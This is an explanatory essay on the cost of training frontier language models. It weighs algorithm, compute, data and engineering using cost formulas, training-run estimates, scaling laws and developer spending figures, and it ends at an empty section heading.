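# Is the algorithm the cheap part of a large language model? Algorithm, compute, data and engineering in the cost of frontier training

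## What the algorithm is, and what "cheap" can mean

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, almost all of which use the Transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Training the first Transformer took an estimated $900 of computer time. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable or most compute-intensive of its time, now costs more than $100 million, although the basic design has changed fairly little. Researchers and commentators draw opposite lessons from this gap in cost, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they mean different things by "the algorithm" and "cheap".

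### How training works

The whole procedure fits in a short program. In *microgpt*, a February 2026 guide on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy walks through 200 lines of plain Python that train a tiny Transformer on 32,000 first names and then generate new ones. The program takes about a minute on a laptop and goes through the same steps as a commercial model.

A tokenizer first turns text into numbers by cutting it into pieces, called tokens, and giving each distinct token an integer. Microgpt has 27 tokens, one for each letter and one that marks where a name begins and ends. Commercial tokenizers use longer pieces. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that one token covers just under four characters of English on average.

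The network then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (16 in microgpt, 16,384 in the largest Llama 3), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, and a larger product gives that token more weight. The weight on token t is proportional to exp(q · k_t / √d), where q is the query, k_t is the key of token t, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Karpathy's example is the name "emma". The query at the second "m" may match the key of the earlier "e", which brings the information that a vowel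 occurred recently to the position where the network predicts the next letter.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In microgpt it expands the vector to four times its length, sets the negative numbers to zero and shrinks the result back. The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to their input, which makes it possible to train deep stacks of layers. Microgpt has one layer and the largest Llama 3 has 126.

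After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The training text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. A network that gives 27 tokens equal probability has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, microgpt's loss falls to about 2.37, equivalent to a typical probability of one in eleven for the correct token.

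What remains is the update. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, yields a gradient for each adjustable number, or parameter: how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

Karpathy uses Adam, a common refinement of this rule that averages recent gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter. The program then repeats these steps with the next name. Training consists of this loop, which updates 4,192 parameters in microgpt and 405 billion in the largest Llama 3 model. Karpathy writes at the top of the code that the file is the complete algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

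### The five things that cost money

"Everything else" covers a great deal, and most of it costs more than the 200 lines. Five items need separate names:

- Core algorithm: the Transformer network, the next-token objective and the gradient-descent update, which together fit in a few hundred lines of code.
- Recipe: all the choices that make the core algorithm work at a given size. For the largest Llama 3 they include a peak learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, a batch size that doubles twice during the run, and six rounds of post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant.
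- Data: for the same model, 15.6 trillion tokens of text, plus the human judgements that post-training requires.
- Parallel engineering: the work of making thousands of chips train one model together, efficiently and without losing the run. Meta used up to 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at once.
- Compute: the chip time itself. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

These items overlap in practice. To filter web pages for the training data, for example, Meta's engineers described what a good page looks like, had the chat version of Llama 2 judge a set of pages against that description, and trained a smaller, faster model on those judgments to score the rest. The filter produces data, but it is itself an algorithm and takes compute to run. Meta also chose the proportions of the data by training several small models on each candidate mix and using them to predict how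 a large model would do. The final mix (roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text) is part of the recipe, though finding it took chip time.

The boundary of the core algorithm is also unclear. Llama 3's new tokenizer raised the amount of English text per token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same compute covers about 24% more text. That gain could be counted under algorithm or data. Post-training includes a stage with a different loss function, which rewards the model for preferring the answers that human annotators preferred. Meta also made one choice of algorithm for an engineering reason: it kept to a standard Transformer, rather than a design that sends each token through only part of the network, because it wanted a stable training run.

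These questions of classification affect the larger dispute. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to greater scale, since the architecture barely changed from Llama 2. Much of the improvement in the data came from filters that Meta's engineers designed and tested. Someone who counts learned filters as part of the data could read the paper as evidence that algorithms mattered little, but anyone who counts them as algorithms would give algorithms a good part of the credit.

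### From parameters and tokens to dollars

Two numbers are enough to estimate the arithmetic in a training run, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many operations and adds another 4N.

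The rule omits the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention blocks, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues considered this work a small fraction of the total if each token's vector is longer than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. The largest Llama 3 easily met this condition for most of its training, with vectors of 16,384 numbers and texts of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA's operation count for this model, which includes attention, is about 9% higher than the rule's. In the last stages of training, which used only about 800 billion tokens, Meta lengthened the texts to 128,000 tokens. The condition still holds at that length, but the omitted work is no longer negligible.

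Published FLOP figures do not all follow the same conventions, which matters when comparing them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points out that Kaplan's group left the vocabulary and position tables out of N, while the later Chinchilla study counted every parameter. This hardly matters for a large model, since these tables hold about 1% of the parameters of the largest Llama 3, but they hold more than a quarter of microgpt's. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N counts only the active parameters, as in the compute table of *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so its totals are roughly half what the rule gives.

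Getting from operations to money takes three more quantities. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never waited for data or for other chips. Utilization, often called MFU, is the share of that peak that a training run uses for useful model computation. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

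For the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 405×10⁹ × 15.6×10¹² ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the figure that Meta reports. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta's utilization lay between 38% and 43%. At 40%:

3.8×10²⁵ ÷ (9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 27 million chip-hours

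At $2 an hour the run costs about $53 million.

Meta's own count is about 16% higher than the formula's result. The model card for the Llama 3.1 family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Lost time probably explains much of the difference. The utilization figure applies only while the run is going, and Meta reports only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so interruptions alone could raise the estimate to nearly 30 million hours. Including the omitted attention work would add a little more. The agreement is good for an estimate based on two public numbers and a round figure for utilization.

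The answer depends more on engineering and the price of chips than on the details of the rule. In benchmark runs on up to 2,304 chips, NVIDIA trained the same design fast enough to process 15.6 trillion tokens in about 21 million chip-hours. Those runs lasted 50 steps on synthetic data, so they show what good tuning can reach, not what a months-long run on 16,000 chips would achieve. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

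| Basis for the estimate | Million H100-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark speed of NVIDIA | 21.4 | $32 million | $43 million | $64 million |
| Formula at 40% utilization | 26.7 | $40 million | $53 million | $80 million |
| Hours published by Meta | 30.8 | $46 million | $62 million | $93 million |

All of these figures cover the computing for a single model. They leave out staff, data and the experiments that came before.

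### Four meanings of "cheap"

Someone who calls the algorithm cheap may mean that it is easy to write down and takes little compute to run at a small size. Nobody seriously disputes this. Microgpt's entire training takes about 200 million operations, by the 6ND rule and with about seven predictions per name. The largest Llama 3 took about 2×10¹⁷ times as many, using a training loop that is the same in outline. From one set of formulas, Press estimates that training costs about $2,700 for a 7-billion-parameter academic model and $20 million to $100 million for a frontier model of 2025. The top figure depends on his guesses about model sizes that developers keep secret.

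A different claim is that the algorithm makes up a small share of the bill. This is true, since the $53 million above is all chip time and the Transformer, a published design, does not appear in it. But the algorithm can still determine how large the bill is, because the chips spend that time executing it. A new method that reached the same result with half the operations would save about $27 million on this one run, even though the method itself would account for almost none of the bill.

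"Cheap" can also refer to the cost of discovery, which depends on how much of the search one counts. Meta chose the size of its largest model by fitting scaling laws, curves that predict a large model's loss from small training runs, to experiments of between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour, the biggest of those experiments would cost about $14,000. The fitted curve pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built almost exactly that. The runs behind this very consequential choice were individually cheap, but a developer makes many such choices and also pays for ideas that fail and models that it never releases. Its research compute includes all of this plus the final training run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the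 Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The error bars are wide, but in all three cases most of the money went to research compute other than the final runs.

The remaining question is whether a newcomer can use the algorithm cheaply at the frontier. That also takes chips, data, a recipe that works at full size and engineers who can keep the training run going, none of which come with the 200 lines.

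An invented case shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on experiments and learns that one setting should shrink as models grow. The finding was very expensive to discover, but it is cheap to write down, as a single line of code, and adds nothing to the cost of the next training run. If the developer publishes it, a rival with $53 million for chips benefits from that research for free. A university group with $50,000 also gets the finding for free, but has too little money to use it at the frontier.

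The four main positions on the cost of frontier models each lean on a different part of this picture:

- The algorithm is the cheap part: the core is short, public and old, and almost all the money goes to other things.
- Scale is the real barrier: what separates a frontier model from a small one is the size of the training run, and few organisations can pay for a run of that size.
- Finding out what works costs the most: the largest expense is the search for the recipe, and the price of the final run conceals it.
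- A different algorithm would not need the scale: today's bills reflect how inefficiently the Transformer learns, and a better method could make most of the spending unnecessary.

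## The case that the algorithm is the cheap part

This argument compares two training runs that used nearly the same design and cost very different amounts. Its holders could state it as follows:

1. The core algorithm is public, and a competent programmer can write all of it in a few hundred lines.
2. Training the first Transformer took about $900 of chip time.
3. Frontier models still use that design with modest changes, and training one takes more than $100 million of chip time.
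4. Something that two runs share cannot explain why one costs so much more than the other. The extra money must have gone to what they do not share: more chips, more data and the engineering to use them.
5. The design was not especially hard to discover either. Competent researchers tend to find ideas of this kind once the hardware makes them worth trying.

On this argument, the algorithm accounts for very little of a frontier model's cost, whether one counts the cost of using the algorithm or of finding it.

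### The price of the first Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained their larger model on a single machine with eight of NVIDIA's P100 chips. It ran for 300,000 steps of about one second each, or 3.5 days:

8 chips × 84 hours = 672 chip-hours

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts the inflation-adjusted cost of this run at $930, which implies about $1.38 per chip-hour. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, which multiplied the chip-hours by the rate a cloud company charged at the time for a three-year commitment. The figure is therefore what an outsider would have paid to rent the machine, and Google's own cost may have been different.

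A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives $670 for the same run without explaining the change. If the chip-hours stayed the same, the implied price per chip-hour fell to $1.00. Epoch AI fills gaps in old price lists with the nearest available substitute, so it most likely chose a different rental price for the P100. Inflation cannot be the reason, since the estimate for GPT-4 barely moved between the two editions, from $78 million to $79 million.

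There is more doubt about how much arithmetic the run took. Vaswani and colleagues report 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, which they calculated by assuming that each chip sustained 9.5 trillion operations per second. Stanford HAI gives 7.4×10¹⁸, about a third as much. The 6ND rule supports the lower figure. The model had 213 million parameters, and each step covered about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 tokens of translation. One part of the network reads the source and the other writes the translation, so each parameter handled roughly 25,000 tokens per step, or 7.5 billion over the whole run:

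6 × 213×10⁶ × 7.5×10⁹ ≈ 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP

On this estimate the chips reached about 40% of the speed that the authors assumed.

### The price of later runs

The same survey gives estimates for later models, using the same rental-price method. RoBERTa is a text model that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are OpenAI's, and Gemini Ultra is Google's.

| Model | Year | Estimated cost of the final training run | Multiple of the 2017 cost |
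|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $930 | 1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,000 | 172 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.3 million | 4,700 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $78 million | 84,000 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $191 million | 206,000 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. His figure may also cover experiments and staff, which could explain why it is higher than the $78 million in the table.

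For 2024, Stanford HAI estimates $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $107 million for Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. DeepSeek-V3, at a reported $6 million, is the well-known exception. Public estimates are scarce after 2024 because developers disclose less and less about how they train their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280 fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* (2025) mentions a claimed tenfold increase for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, but that claim doesn't establish a price. The best-supported figures for a frontier run are therefore about two years old and probably too low for 2026 models.

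The gap is much wider in operations than in dollars. Gemini Ultra took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. That is 6.8 million times the survey's figure for the first Transformer, or 2.2 million times the figure in the original paper. The dollar ratio is only 206,000 because arithmetic became cheaper. By the survey's numbers, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $126 in 2017 and $3.83 for Gemini Ultra, a fall by a factor of 33. (With the original paper's count, the factor is 11.)

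Better chips explain a good part of this fall. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar that compounds to roughly a factor of eight over the six and a half years between the two models. That rate is for 32-bit arithmetic, the format of the 2017 run, and leaves out the further speed that later chips gained from shorter number formats. The 2017 run would have cost about $28 at Gemini Ultra's price per operation.

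### Why estimates for the same model disagree

The prices in the table assume that the developer rents its chips by the hour from a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues prefer to start from the purchase price of the hardware and charge the training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. This is the amortized cost. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more performance for the money. Without the electricity, their formula comes to

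cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × (hours of use ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. As an invented example, take a chip that is worth $30,000 together with its share of the servers and network. It would cost about $1.10 per hour of training.

Estimates based on rental prices are about twice the amortized figure on average, because a cloud company's prices have to cover its buildings, staff and idle chips, plus a profit. Large developers mostly own their chips or negotiate private rates, so Cottier and colleagues expect list prices to overstate what these developers pay. But the amortized figure leaves out the data center building, its staff and maintenance, which an owner also pays for. The real cost to a developer is probably between the two.

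The choice of method can matter a great deal for particular models. GPT-4 cost $78 million by the rental method and $40 million by the amortized one. Gemini Ultra cost $191 million and $30 million, a factor of more than six, so which model cost more depends on the method. The $30 million figure depends heavily on the value assigned to Google's TPUs, the chips Google made and used to train Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate that value because Google rents out TPUs but does not sell them. For the fourth generation they arrived at about $5,200 per chip, a compromise between a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for.

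Cost estimates for the largest Llama 3.1 model also depend on the assumed price per chip-hour. At $2 each, Meta's published chip-hours come to $62 million. Reaching the $170 million in Stanford HAI's survey with the same number of hours requires a price of about $5.50. Any figure for a model's cost should therefore be accompanied by who is paying and on what terms.

The growth rate of training costs is more certain than the costs themselves, because an error that doubles every estimate leaves the growth rate unchanged. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The amortized cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year between 2016 and the end of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gives a factor of 2.5. The factor rose to about 2.9 when they left out the models trained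 on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain. At 2.4 per year, the cost doubles roughly every nine months, and the most expensive run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei's remark suggests that the industry may have reached that figure earlier.

This uncertainty does not undermine the second and third premises. Even with the highest estimate for 2017 and the lowest for Gemini Ultra, the later run cost more than 30,000 times as much.

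### Short programs and a thought experiment

The first premise is the easiest to check because the programs are public. Besides the 200-line microgpt, Karpathy published nanoGPT around the start of 2023. It has about 300 lines for the model and another 300 for the training loop, and it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

These programs are good evidence that the algorithm is easy to write down and learn, but weaker evidence that the rest is minor. NanoGPT is short partly because it calls PyTorch, a large software library that many engineers have spent years making fast. Microgpt uses no such library and is extremely slow as a result. At its speed on a laptop, the arithmetic for training the largest Llama 3 model would take about 360 billion years. People who make the argument can accept this, because they already say the difficulty lies in engineering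 and chips.

The fifth premise, about discovery, is harder to test. Its best-known statement is a 2018 thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined giving capable graduate students from 1990 everything from 2017 except the AI research, including the computers, software tools, data and a big budget. He thought it plausible that 20 good students with decent management could come close to the best results of 2017 in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) within three years. If they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month about which approach to explore, he thought they would more likely than not succeed. As support, he mentioned that he had independently arrived at two well-known algorithms while writing about AI safety.

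Twenty students for three years is 60 person-years. Even at $330,000 a year, the median compensation Cottier and colleagues use for research staff at AI companies, the students would cost about $20 million, well below the rental-price estimate for GPT-4. If Christiano was right, anyone who already had the hardware could cheaply rediscover the ideas of nearly three decades.

The thought experiment can support only limited conclusions. It is a considered guess that nobody can test. The students get the expensive things for free, and Christiano did not say how big the "big budget" was, so the total could be far above $20 million. They also start in 1990, when neural networks trained by backpropagation were already a prominent approach, and he was less willing to bet on students who lacked that starting point. He was also more tentative about generative models, which include language models,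 though he thought models that predict one item after another, as language models do, would work reasonably well.

Christiano also thought the answer depended on whether progress consists of a few big insights or of many small things that people have to work out by trial and error. He expected his students to fall slightly short of the best results because they would miss some of the small things. Someone can agree with him that no deep insight is needed and still think that working out the small things is very expensive.

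Karpathy gives a supporting example from history in *nature of progress in deep learning*. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, used a design and a training method that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, would have recognized easily in 1989. Karpathy is inclined to credit the advance to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and cheaper in between. The example suggests that a good idea can go unused for two decades until the hardware is fast enough, although it does not show whether other ideas from 1989 would have worked just as well on the chips of 2012.

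### From price to contribution

The argument succeeds as a claim about what training costs. A developer who lacks $100 million will not get a frontier model by learning the algorithm better. But the comparison between 2017 and today cannot show that the algorithm contributed little to what frontier models can do, though many people who make the argument infer this. The reasons lie mostly in premises two and four.

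The two runs produced different kinds of model. The 2017 model only translated sentences. Its makers trained one version on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and another on 36 million pairs of English and French ones, and neither could have answered a question about history or fixed a piece of code. The $930 is what it cost to run the algorithm at that small size. For Gemini Ultra, the cost of running the algorithm is the entire $191 million.

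The price of a training run leaves out the cost of developing the idea behind it. Vaswani and colleagues credit one member of the team, Niki Parmar, with designing and testing "countless model variants". Their paper lists results for 18 variants of the smaller model, which took 12 hours to train on the same machine. At $1.38 per chip-hour, 18 runs of that length would have cost roughly $2,400, more than twice the famous $930. That estimate excludes the unlisted variants and the salaries of eight researchers.

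The more serious difficulty is with the fourth premise. If two runs share an algorithm, the comparison between them can reveal the effect of everything except the algorithm. To see what the algorithm contributes, one has to change it and hold the compute roughly constant. Vaswani and colleagues did something close to this when they compared their model with earlier translation systems. They scored each system with BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones, where higher is better. These are the results for single models translating from English to German:

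| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's earlier system | 24.6 | 2.3×10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 9.6×10¹⁸ |
| MoE, an earlier mixture-of-experts model | 26.0 | 2.0×10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, smaller model | 27.3 | 3.3×10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger model | 28.4 | 2.3×10¹⁹ |

The larger Transformer scored nearly four points higher than GNMT with the same compute. The smaller one beat all three older systems with between a third and a seventh of their compute. From English to French, the best earlier result came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. The ensemble took 1.2×10²¹ FLOP, about 50 times as much as the Transformer that surpassed it. That factor overstates the Transformer's advantage, because ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a small gain in quality. The best earlier single model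 took about five times as much compute as the Transformer. These figures are rough because "Attention Is All You Need" assumed a speed for each type of chip.

Even the factor of five changes how the $930 should be interpreted. The first Transformer was cheap to train partly because it was a better algorithm. At the same price per operation, the French ensemble would have cost nearly $50,000. The low price of the 2017 run is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm mattered little, and may be evidence that it mattered a lot.

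The larger bill also doesn't show what a better algorithm saved. If Google had needed five times the compute for the same result, Gemini Ultra would have cost almost $1 billion instead of $191 million. It would take experiments to find out whether a fivefold advantage measured on small translation models holds, shrinks or grows at Gemini Ultra's size, because a list of expenses doesn't contain that information.

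Algorithmic advances also help explain why anyone would want to spend so much on one run. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* points out that limits on parallel work, in algorithms as well as hardware, had restricted the size of models and how much training they could usefully take. It describes compute as "often complementary to algorithmic advances". The Transformer loosened one of these limits. The recurrent networks that preceded it process a text in order, and each step depends on the one before, so a passage of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 successive steps in every layer. During training, an attention layer handles all 1,000 positions at once, in a number of successive steps that does not grow with the length of the text, which suits chips built to do thousands of calculations simultaneously.

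Since 2017, essentially the same design has kept improving with millions of times more compute. Another design might not have, so this is part of what the algorithm contributed. It also undermines the fourth premise, because a shared design can help explain the difference in price. If the Transformer had stopped improving after a thousandfold increase in compute, Google would have had little reason to pay for Gemini Ultra.

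## The case that scale is the real barrier

When a design keeps improving with more compute, whoever can supply that compute has an advantage. People who see scale as the real barrier therefore think a short, public algorithm does little to help a newcomer, because the same code produces a weak model on a small budget.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known historical argument for this view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search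 with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning, which uses still more computation, then beat the older statistical methods.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computers will never get faster. Building in human knowledge helps within a single project, but over a longer period the price of computation falls so far that a general method overtakes the specialized one.

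Sutton's essay supports the scale view only indirectly. He compares kinds of algorithm as well as amounts of compute, and he singles out search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows. His argument also depends on computation getting cheaper for everyone, which should make scale less of a barrier over time. Scale remains a barrier only if the compute used in frontier runs grows faster than its price falls, as it has so far. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year up to 2023, even though each operation became cheaper, so a newcomer who waits can afford to match an older frontier run but not a current one.

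Based on this history, the scaling hypothesis predicts that networks will keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more data, even if they add few new ideas. It won many supporters in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. The model had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen made the case at length that year in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

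### What the scaling law predicts

Scaling laws put numbers on the hypothesis. The most widely used one comes from the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set their starting size. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

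The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the published values suffered from rounding and from a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

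To compare two budgets, suppose a developer always divides its compute between parameters (N) and tokens (D) to minimize loss, with compute equal to 6ND. The dollar figures are based on 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost of chip time | $14 | $14 million |
| Parameters | 260 million | 312 billion |
| Training tokens | 6.4 billion | 5.3 trillion |
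| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.569 | 0.048 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.541 | 0.046 |
| Predicted total loss | 2.93 | 1.91 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 1 in 19 | 1 in 7 |

The program is the same in both columns. A million times as much compute reduces the avoidable part of the loss by a factor of about 12. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a third of the avoidable loss that remains, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. By this formula, a developer can reliably improve a model by adding compute, but the amount needed rises steeply.

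The exact value for the large run is unreliable. The formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, far below the scale of the 10²⁵ column. The original constants give almost the same predicted loss for the small run, 2.92, but 1.84 instead of 1.91 for the large run. That difference is bigger than the 0.05 that the corrected formula gives for a step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted widened.

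The constants also depend on the data and the training recipe. For a run of Llama 3's size, the corrected formula gives an optimum of about 17 tokens per parameter, while Meta's experiments indicated 41.

### From lower loss to a more useful model

The formula leaves out post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and is updated to make successful attempts more likely. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two models with the same loss on ordinary text can differ greatly in how well they solve problems after post-training.

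The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers train small models on far more text per parameter than this because small models are cheaper to serve.

Users also can't tell from a loss of 1.91 what the model can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead related training compute directly to test scores. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate the separate effects of compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual model.

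In their data, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's expected score from 50% to about 69%. A difference in loss of 0.05 can therefore matter a good deal to users.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model at the start of their period, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%. On the scale of their regression (the logarithm of the odds), this is a gain of 2.5, and they attribute the following amounts to each factor:

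| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Methods particular to the developer | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. A study of 809 models concludes that 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from compute. The share is much lower away from the frontier, and across all the models compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

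This comparison almost certainly overstates GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside guess of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 2.8 billion H100-hours at 40% utilization. The chip estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI had only about 2.1 billion H100-hours for all purposes in 2024, the year before GPT-4.5 came out.

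Even if the true figure were a tenth of the guess, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute was guessed in the same way, and compute remained the largest factor.

### What developers spend on compute

A newcomer has to match more than the cost of a single training run, because the leading developers also pay for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

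Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compiled their spending, and Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives Anthropic's 2025 total from its prospectus.

| Developer | Period | Compute spending | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026, planned | about $50 billion | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic | third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | nearly $40 billion |
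| Anthropic | 2025 | $7.33 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | $192 million | $384 million |
| MiniMax | first three quarters of 2025 | $180 million | $240 million |

In 2025, Anthropic spent about 19 times as much as Z.ai and 31 times as much as MiniMax, partly because it had more customers. On compute for research and training alone, Anthropic spent about seven times as much as the other two combined, based on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $4.1 billion for Anthropic.

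The leading developers use most of their compute to make models. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A newcomer could rent some of the rest if it had the money, but a company without customers would struggle to borrow on the scale that the leaders can. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* nevertheless identified nearly $50 billion in debt financing and considers a shortage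 of finance unlikely to be the first thing that stops such growth. By late 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts about $70 billion of that within the next 12 months.

### Could better ideas close a tenfold gap?

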